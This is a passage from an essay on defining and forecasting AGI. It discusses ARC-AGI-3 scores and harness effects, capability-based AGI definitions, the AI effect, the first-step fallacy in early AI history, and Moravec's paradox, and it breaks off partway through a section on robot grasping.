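The technology writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8 per cent both scandalously bad and scandalously good. People manage the games with reasonable ease, but the company's previous model had scored less than half a per cent. Scores on earlier versions of the test had also risen quickly. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

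### One model, two scores

Astra has a second verified score on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9 per cent. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs.

ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's model. It passes on the notes the model writes for itself, but not the private reasoning that led to them. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the game's history when it grows too long.

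OpenAI had found out in July how much this matters, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. Its engineers saw that the model had to work out the game afresh after every move, and that the harness dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. Its score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent on every setting.

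It isn't obvious which score is the fair one. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. A test with Duke University supports the ban. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. Keeping one's own reasoning from one move to the next is a much smaller advantage. People do it without trying, and they too would play worse if they forgot the plan after every move and had only a notepad.

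Astra's 62.7 per cent, from the standard harness, is still the better figure for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the jump from Sol's 7.8 to Astra's 62.7 is still enormous.

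Chollet's definition also requires a unit for measuring efficiency. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. Measured in money, it was far less efficient than the human testers. Its best run cost about $19,000, which is at least roughly $139 a game, since the run covered 135 games at most. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

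Neither unit measures what a model learned before the test. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model to come out after ARC-AGI-3's format was published, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games like ARC-AGI-3's, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the ARC-AGI-3 score measures practised skill, which Chollet wanted to separate from intelligence.

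### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of these abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental tests. The team chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points and tested two models. The team includes people with very different expectations of AI, among them the sceptic Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

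| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and in another, whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps is likely to know that they are mouldy. To test whether the model can store memories, an examiner might ask it to summarise a draft of a novel that it read the day before. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability and full marks for mathematics.

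Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine can use its strengths to work around such gaps and so hide them, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no long-term memory can keep a whole conversation or a large body of code in its working memory, which looks like long-term memory until a task lasts for weeks. The condensed histories that helped Astra at ARC-AGI-3 may be another example.

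Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a model that can't store new memories still scores above 50 per cent. He uses a family of averages controlled by a number, p. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. When p is 0, it is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and when p is −1, the lowest scores dominate. Averaging the results for p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent, its total in the first version of the definition, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

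Fourati's objection to the plain average is sound, but his replacement depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are, so he replaces zeros with a millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, whereas a billionth would have given 8 per cent. He is also encouraged that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on unrelated scales can match by chance, and other models passed 90 per cent on that test within a year.

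Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection in 2007, against an earlier proposal to give machines human intelligence tests. Such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of special-purpose programs for answering test questions, which is safe to assume of a person but not of a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by describing kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions. Examiners can then always write new questions, which makes it harder for a model to pass by having learned the answers. A model could still pass if it had each ability separately but couldn't combine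 them over a month's work.

The definition also leaves out the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the underlying list has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. A model could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to fold a shirt. Leaving these abilities out suits a definition based on intellectual work, but it assumes that controlling a hand isn't part of the mind.

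The main difficulty for a forecaster is that the percentage doesn't show how far away AGI is. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all between the two models, so someone who extended each ability's trend separately would conclude that AGI will never arrive.

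### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Legg and Hutter give the examples of memory and arithmetic, which people once thought of as hallmarks of intelligence and which are now trivial for a computer. People stopped seeing chess as a sign of intelligence too, once computers could play it largely by searching through moves.

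Whether this is unreasonable depends on what people meant by intelligence. Toosi and colleagues quote Minsky's description of AI as making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by men". By that standard, a success still counts as AI however the machine achieves it. His looser definition of intelligence, as a name for mental processes we can't yet explain, makes the AI effect unavoidable, because a process stops counting once we can explain it.

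One explanation of the effect, roughly the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, is that critics keep changing the criteria for AGI as machines master mathematics, art and other tasks that people thought only humans could do. The other is that a machine's success shows that the test never measured what people thought it did. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which psychologists infer from performance. An instrument can mislead, as when a match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

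It is sometimes possible to tell whether a critic is right to drop a test. A machine that passes a test of general ability should be able to do most of the other things that people who pass it can do. Deep Blue couldn't, so people had good reason to drop chess as a sign of intelligence. If a machine can do those other things and the critic still demands a new test, the critic is probably moving the goalposts. It also helps if the critic wrote down beforehand what a pass would mean. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, announcing that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. That protects it from being accused of changing its mind, but it also means the test could never have settled whether a machine has AGI.

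On either reading, tests become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score too high for it to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated when run with the Provider Adapter, since Astra's six reasoning settings all score between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has dropped three tests from its index that the top models had largely mastered.

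The people who write replacement tests often choose questions because machines fail them. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent, while chatbots were scoring above 90 per cent on popular older tests. Selecting questions this way guarantees low scores at first, so those scores are very weak evidence of how far machines have to go. On ARC-AGI-3, every model initially scored below 1 per cent, but six months later one had reached 62.7 per cent.

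ARC Prize openly works in a similar way. It says its tests measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI, and that the tests have to change as the models improve. The latest test will show a wide gap as long as somebody can think of a task that people find easy and machines can't do.

### Has AGI arrived?

Astra's release in September 2026 started a dispute about whether AGI already exists. TNW treats Astra's benchmark score of 99.9 per cent as the basis for OpenAI's side of the dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that score as the limit of what the benchmark can measure, and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

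However, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and playing unfamiliar games is poor evidence of that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. In late October, EconoTimes still considered it an open question whether Astra met OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a system to be AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology can be very profitable, as the iPhone has been.

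ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which stops short of saying that it isn't AGI.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares several definitions and gives examples of where the best models still fall short. It says they are weaker than experts at original research and at leading a company, and can't make a sandwich or beat the children's game Pokémon, which takes days but is simpler than most office jobs. The Pokémon example no longer holds, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI also says the model has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which weakens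 the research example but doesn't show that a model can choose a worthwhile problem or run a laboratory.

The ability to make a sandwich matters only if AGI includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such work from AGI and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. By their definition, a model might be AGI even if it can't make a sandwich, but not if it can't remember yesterday's conversation. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, which they tested almost a year before Astra came out. Testing Astra on the same tasks would at least show whether it also scores zero for storing memories.

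## Why does a first success look like most of the way?

Forecasters can't use any of these definitions to estimate how much work remains, so they mostly judge by what machines have already done. If an early success makes them overestimate how much of the work is finished, their forecasts will tend to be too early instead of erring in both directions. Chess shows how this can happen.

### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

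Early AI researchers took chess seriously because its rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and people think of good players as clever. In 1958 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared what researchers said about chess programs with how the programs played. In 1955 Newell thought the mechanisms he was suggesting for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. A year later a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1957 another program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own program, which still had bugs, as good in the opening. That year they also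 wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would let machines prove important theorems and compose serious music.

Others then made bigger claims. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. A philosopher at the same meeting said machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

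The optimists made two leaps, from legal chess to championship chess and from championship chess to general intelligence. Engineers eventually managed the first, long after Simon's deadline, but no chess program has managed the second. To explain the difference, Dreyfus argued that a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then "counts out" the possible moves, considering fewer than 100 positions in all. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It could replace zeroing in with counting out because the rules of chess define every legal move, but no rules define everything a person might do in a kitchen.

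But Hubert Dreyfus was too pessimistic about "counting out", or checking possible moves one by one. He thought there were too many possible moves for chess programs to cope with, but in 1967 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) beat him.

### A world made of blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that could converse in typed English about a simulated table of blocks and pyramids. A person could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program would work out what "it" referred to, move the block and then answer questions about what it had done. The program had a complete list of its blocks, and they never slipped, unlike the real blocks that had given Minsky and Papert so much trouble.

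Adding blocks makes such a world complicated very quickly. The table shows how many ways different blocks can be stacked into towers, ignoring where each tower stands. With three blocks, for example, there is one way to leave them all separate, six ways to stack two and leave one, and six ways to stack all three.

| Blocks | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
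| 20 | About 3.3 × 10²⁰ |

A computer that checked a million arrangements a second would take a minute to check every arrangement of ten blocks and about ten million years to check every arrangement of twenty. SHRDLU avoided most of this checking by following rules, such as clearing the top of a block before lifting it. But rules like this work only if the programmer knows everything that could matter.

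Suppose a blocks program keeps track of ten objects and three relations between them, such as "on" and "beside". It has 10 × 9 × 3 = 270 possible facts to keep up to date. A program for a kitchen with 1,000 objects and 20 relations would have nearly 20 million. In the blocks world, a programmer can write down in advance which facts change when a block moves. This is harder in a kitchen, where pulling a tablecloth may move the plates and moving a chair may block a door. Working out which facts an action changes, without checking all of them, is one version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

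Dreyfus's *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) describes how researchers put off this problem by building "micro-worlds", in which they decided beforehand what could be relevant. They assumed that they could extend their methods to common sense, but Dreyfus knows of no successful follow-up. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, he gave the example of Janet, who plans to give Jack a kite for his birthday, but he already has one and will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that the new kite goes back. A programmer might add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, because somebody may already have too many marbles.

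The researchers knew the difference between a toy problem and a real one. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application for military research money, contrasts "toy" problems such as puzzles and games with the problem of collecting and organising general knowledge. The laboratory was still confident that its methods would carry over, and *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* based this confidence partly on "past successes". By 1977, in a passage Mitchell quotes, Winograd himself was comparing AI to medieval alchemy, though he added that the alchemists' experience had supplied the data for chemistry.

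### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel saw the same thing in machine translation. Researchers made a lot of progress in the first year, so many of them felt strongly that a working system was "just around the corner". Bar-Hillel, quoted by Dreyfus, explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. By the mid-1960s, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years.

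This explains why the forecasts tend to be too early. Suppose a project consists of ten problems, and each takes twice as long as the one before, from one month for the first to 512 months for the last. Researchers who work from easiest to hardest will have solved five of them after 31 months. If they expect the other five to take as long, they will forecast another 31 months, but those five will take 992 months, or nearly 83 years.

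These researchers have a complete list of the problems, but they count them without knowing how hard each one is. Because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, forecasts based on this count are usually too early. They can still turn out right, or even too late, if research speeds up enough or if one method solves several of the remaining problems at once.

Knowing about the mistake doesn't prevent it. Bar-Hillel collected failed predictions, including a 1957 claim that in about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 he gave what he considered a better estimate, five years, for a reliable, versatile print reader, but there still wasn't one when the five years were up.

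Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" for treating success on a limited task as a measured part of the distance to general intelligence. He credits his brother Stuart with the best-known joke about it, that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flight to the moon. Dreyfus used a similar image in his own 1965 paper, in response to a well-known anthology whose editors had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He pointed out that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon.

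In the same paper he asked whether AI was like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon, where the method can never get there. Bar-Hillel's observation about translation supports only the first possibility. A forecaster should choose a later date if problems keep getting harder. But if the method can't reach the goal, people will need another one, and the forecaster can't use the first method's progress to estimate the date.

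Dreyfus compared early success in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) he went further and wrote that there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI or that AI was even possible. But a successful first step doesn't show whether the last one will succeed or fail. A reviewer of one of his books in the New York Review of Books accepted that small successes had made researchers overconfident but questioned how significant much of this was.

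Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, was ruder, and mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The fallacy isn't limited to programs built from rules. The roboticist Brooks built successful insect-like robots that reacted directly to what their sensors detected. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then started work on Cog, a humanoid robot that they hoped would talk, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and said that the team had been making progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected. Dreyfus replied that the students wouldn't have left if the project had been making progress. That is a weak argument, since students leave projects for many reasons, but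 moving from insect-like robots to a humanlike one does seem to have been much harder than the project's founders expected.

### Names that promise too much

Researchers can also make a first step look bigger by what they call it. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) introduced the term "wishful mnemonic" for a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it carries out part of understanding.

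Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats one of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If somebody renames the second label G1073, the program works as before, but it now appears to contain only a link from HAPPINESS to G1073. The meaning came from the English words, which only people could read.

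McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself. Ireson-Paine, summarising the paper 33 years later, describes another, in which a researcher lists the faults of a program's first version and then acts as if this were the same as having written the second. Other people then have less reason to work on the problem, because somebody seems to have solved it already.

Ambitious descriptions of results can have the same effect. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem, one of the first in Euclid, was that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus found the same proof attributed to Pappus (about AD 300). In 1960 the program's author wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Dreyfus considered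 this prediction "totally discredited" by 1965.

"Reasoning" and "chain of thought" are current examples. Both refer to a language model writing intermediate text before its answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the researchers who popularised the method left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning, but still called their paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that products present this text to users as the model's thinking, although users often don't see all of it.

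These systems do better on McDermott's test than the program about happiness does. If engineers renamed "reasoning" G0034, a model that solves more problems after writing intermediate text would still do so. The name doesn't account for the model's score, but it may lead people to expect abilities that the score doesn't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for fluent language in general, which suggests a mind more strongly than the evidence supports.

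A score can mislead if the test has a wishful name. Mitchell gives the example of the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which machines outscored the people researchers had tested. Newspapers and websites then reported that machines understood language better than people. But the benchmark covered a very limited kind of understanding, and programs could often find the right answers from statistical patterns that had little to do with understanding language.

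### The illusion of understanding

Yudkowsky blames AI's embarrassments on how easily people believe they understand intelligence. In a 2008 chapter, he points out that making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, but astronomers don't have a reputation for promising to make stars and then failing.

In experiments, people were similarly overconfident about how well they understood everyday devices. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, 16 Yale graduate students rated their understanding of 48 things on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock or a helicopter, and rated their understanding of those four again. They rated it once more after answering a difficult question about each, such as how to pick the lock. Their ratings fell when they tried to explain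 the devices, and 33 undergraduates in a second experiment showed the same pattern.

People overrated some kinds of knowledge more than others. Their ratings fell less when the researchers tested them on facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. People apparently mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked together.

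Intelligence might produce an even stronger illusion of understanding, since people watch others think and talk all day and can observe some of their own thoughts. But this is an analogy, and the students were overrating their understanding of devices that engineers could explain, whereas nobody could explain intelligence. They also weren't forecasting anything, so the experiments can't show how many years earlier such an illusion would make a forecast.

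Programmers should be less vulnerable, because a computer can't run a vague explanation. Dreyfus describes a case in which programming did make a researcher less confident. In 1961 Newell and Simon wrote that the processes of thinking were no longer "completely mysterious", and Simon soon added that the mystery of intuition and judgement was beginning to dissolve. In December 1962, after trying to organise several problem-solving programs, Newell admitted that most of the difficulties he had found remained at least partly unsolved. But a working program tests its author's understanding of only one task, and it can easily make the author more confident about all the others.

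### Four fallacies in one paper

Mitchell's 2021 paper brings most of these explanations together. She blames overconfident forecasts on four mistaken assumptions:

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines.
- Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean the same for machines as for people.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

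She illustrates the first with announcements that called Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 steps towards something much greater. Her fourth is the most controversial. She cites evidence that people think partly with the brain systems that control their senses and movements, and argues that emotions and social life may also be inseparable from intelligence. If she is right, forecasters who compare a computer's speed with the brain's leave out much of what intelligence depends on.

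*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* disagrees with much of that paper but accepts that the first-step fallacy is real. The reviewer says that a narrow success can still carry over a little to other tasks. For example, DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which could learn several games. The reviewer also guesses that GPT-3 had 1 per cent of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001 per cent. A person would then have 100 times as much as GPT-3, and GPT-3 1,000 times as much as the chess program, so by ratio GPT-3 would be closer to the person. But the percentages are invented, and comparing them by ratio already assumes that progress comes by multiplication.

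The 2016 survey suggests that machine-learning researchers have not learned the lesson of the second fallacy, though the reviewer thinks they have. The survey's respondents expected machines to fold laundry years before they could write a sorting program.

The reviewer's best objection is that even if human reasoning depends on emotions and a body, other kinds of intelligence may not. The reviewer also argues that if the body does some of the computing, a machine might need at most a hundred times more computing power, which would only delay human-level AI. One commenter gives a better reason to want a body, which is that a machine could use it to run experiments. A baby learns what pushing does by pushing a block and then leaving it alone, and this is much harder to learn from watching videos.

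### What has changed since 2021

Mitchell also made claims about what deep learning could and could not do. The results in the table come mostly from tests described earlier.

| Claim in 2021 | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are far from people's general ability to read and answer questions | GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and colleagues | Overtaken, at least on tests |
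| Deep learning often fails to learn abstract ideas that carry over to new situations | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the standard harness | Largely overtaken |
| Nobody knows how to give machines common sense | GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, including everyday facts | Overtaken for many written questions, unsettled for physical action |
| Deep learning systems make unpredictable errors in unfamiliar situations | Claude Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one unfamiliar puzzle game | Still stands, though the errors are harder to find |
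| Networks take in data passively and have no body | Models now play games and operate computers, but most still have no body | Partly overtaken |
| AI winters are likely to return | None has so far | Undecided |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly says that, within limited areas, current models can generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but that they lack a body, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning from experience. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories fits the last of these.

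Some of the forecasts that Mitchell quotes as overconfident also look better now. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks a few orders of magnitude bigger, and that hardware engineers would provide them. Much bigger networks did read much better. In 2008 Legg predicted that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Going by GPT-5's 57 per cent in 2025, he was too early, but perhaps by only a few years.

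### When a first step leads on

Language models are the best counterexample to the first-step fallacy. Their basic training task, predicting the next piece of a text, is narrow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in the number of a network's adjustable weights cut its prediction error by about 16 per cent, if it also had enough data and training. In the same year GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could translate, do short sums and answer questions after seeing a few examples, although it had been trained only to predict text.

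Companies later added other kinds of training, such as rewarding models for answers that people preferred or that a program could check, so size alone doesn't explain everything Astra can do. But engineers built on the same first step instead of having to abandon it, and they didn't have to solve translation, programming and essay writing one at a time.

One reason may be that predicting text includes many other problems. To predict the last line of a worked sum, it helps to do the sum, and to predict the end of the story about Jack's kite, it helps to know which kite goes back. By contrast, winning at chess doesn't require knowing anything about presents. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later welcomed neural networks because a network can learn a skill that nobody has a theory of. But in 1965 Hubert Dreyfus had claimed that machines with flexible, everyday intelligence could not be digital computers,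 and language models run on digital chips.

One sign that could have helped tell the two cases apart in advance is whether a program can do things that nobody specifically built it to do. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program could not, and SHRDLU would have needed new code for almost any new subject, but GPT-3 could do many such things in 2020. This was a good reason to expect more from GPT-3 than from the others, and the reviewer of Mitchell's paper argued much the same in 2021. Steady improvement would not have been enough to go on, because chess programs also improved steadily as computers got faster, and they could still do nothing else when they beat the champion.

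But breadth can mislead too. In the late 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver handled several kinds of puzzle with one method, which must have looked like breadth at the time, but it never came close to general intelligence. Rosenblatt's perceptron could do very little, yet its descendants now dominate the field. Breadth shows the range of tasks a method can already handle, but not whether or when it will produce lasting memory or manual skill.

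The 2022 survey showed that most experts did not see what was coming, even after GPT-3. Some may have learned from chess and SHRDLU to distrust an impressive first step, but the survey didn't ask why they expected so little.

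## Why were seeing, walking and handling objects expected to be easy?

Early AI researchers were too impressed by their programs' success at chess and with toy blocks, and they underrated what a toddler can do. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

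Minsky attributed the mistake to poor self-knowledge. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, he argued that we are more aware of simple mental processes that work badly than of complex ones that work flawlessly, so we shouldn't trust our offhand judgements about which of our abilities are simple. He also thought that adults find common sense obvious because they no longer remember how they acquired it as infants.

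Brooks's explanation, written in 2002, is that early AI researchers treated intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, calculus and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair, or walking from the bedroom to the living room, didn't count, because children of four or five do these things without effort. The habit persisted in 2017, when researchers at DeepMind described the board game Go as among "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell cites Gary Marcus's reply that charades, which people find easy, is much harder than Go for a machine.

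Only Moravec's version predicts which tasks will be hard for machines. If Minsky is right, people can't tell whether a task will be hard or easy to build from the fact that it feels effortless.

### What the early researchers expected

The most famous evidence of the misjudgement is Papert's (1966) memo *The Summer Vision Project*, in which he set MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, their programs were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August, they would move on to patterned objects, such as a cigarette packet, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was for the programs to name the objects.

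The programs would measure colour and texture at each point of the picture, join neighbouring points on the same surface into regions, trace the outlines and compare them with stored descriptions. The description of a cylinder, for example, would include one smooth convex face and another with two parallel straight edges and two parallel curved ones.

People often tell this as the story of professors who asked an undergraduate to solve computer vision over the summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, says this is only partly true. He heard Minsky tell a class that the group was "not so naïve" and had a specific early goal, and that it put the undergraduate Gerald Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. The memo supports Minsky's account, since the plan it describes covers only part of a system, starts with the simplest scenes and divides the work among eleven named people.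 The stated hope was for a landmark in pattern recognition, but one of the eleven, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, calls his write-up of that summer's programs "of no technical interest" in *Summer Vision Programs*.

Even setting the legend aside, the schedule was far too short. The memo had scheduled blocks before cups, and the same laboratory then spent several years on its block-building robot. In a passage quoted in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed to know which kinds of objects were likely to be there.

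The engineers who built the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, between about 1966 and 1972, took seeing and moving more seriously. Shakey had a television camera, range finders, bump sensors and a planning program called STRIPS. For each action, STRIPS listed the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action would change. If somebody told Shakey to push a block off a platform, STRIPS could work out that the robot had to be on the platform, needed a ramp to get there, and should therefore push the ramp into place first.

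A plan like this has only a few steps, such as "push the ramp to the platform". To carry out that step, Shakey had to find the ramp in a camera picture, drive up to it at the right angle and keep it straight while pushing. STRIPS could plan actions that Shakey couldn't perform, and the robot worked only in a small world of rooms, doors, ramps and boxes.

Simon reportedly said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". Mitchell, who found the remark in a 1985 book by Douglas Hofstadter, takes it to mean that students of the mind needn't worry about unconscious perception. That seems fair, but Simon was talking about what is interesting, not what is easy to build, and in 1960 he had expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical work. The remark is better evidence that leading researchers ignored perception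 than that they expected machines to master it soon.

Newell (1983) recalls that AI researchers regarded recognition as relatively trivial compared with the problems their programs solved. Psychologists neglected movement too, and as late as 2005 one of them called motor behaviour the "Cinderella of psychology".

### Picking up a mug

Someone reaching for a mug they have never seen before would probably describe this as one action, but engineers building a robot to do it have to deal with at least four problems.

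The person just notices the mug, but the robot first has to find it. A camera produces a grid of perhaps two million points, with three numbers for the colour of each, and nothing in the grid marks where the mug ends and the table begins. The robot has to group the points that belong to the mug despite shadows, reflections and any pattern on the china. It also has to estimate the mug's distance and the shape of its far side, which the camera can't see. Then it must choose where to put its fingers and find a path for the arm that doesn't knock over the milk. An arm with seven joints can usually put its hand in the same place in infinitely many ways.

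Next, the robot has to judge how hard to grip. If a thumb and a finger each press on opposite sides with a force *N*, friction can hold up a weight of at most 2*μN*, where *μ* measures the friction between skin and china. A mug of mass *m* weighs *mg*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so each side has to press with at least *mg*/(2*μ*). The table uses plausible values for *μ*.

| | Dry china (*μ* = 0.5) | Wet china (*μ* = 0.2) |
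|---|---|---|
| Empty mug, 350 g | 3.4 newtons | 8.6 newtons |
| Full mug, 650 g | 6.4 newtons | 15.9 newtons |

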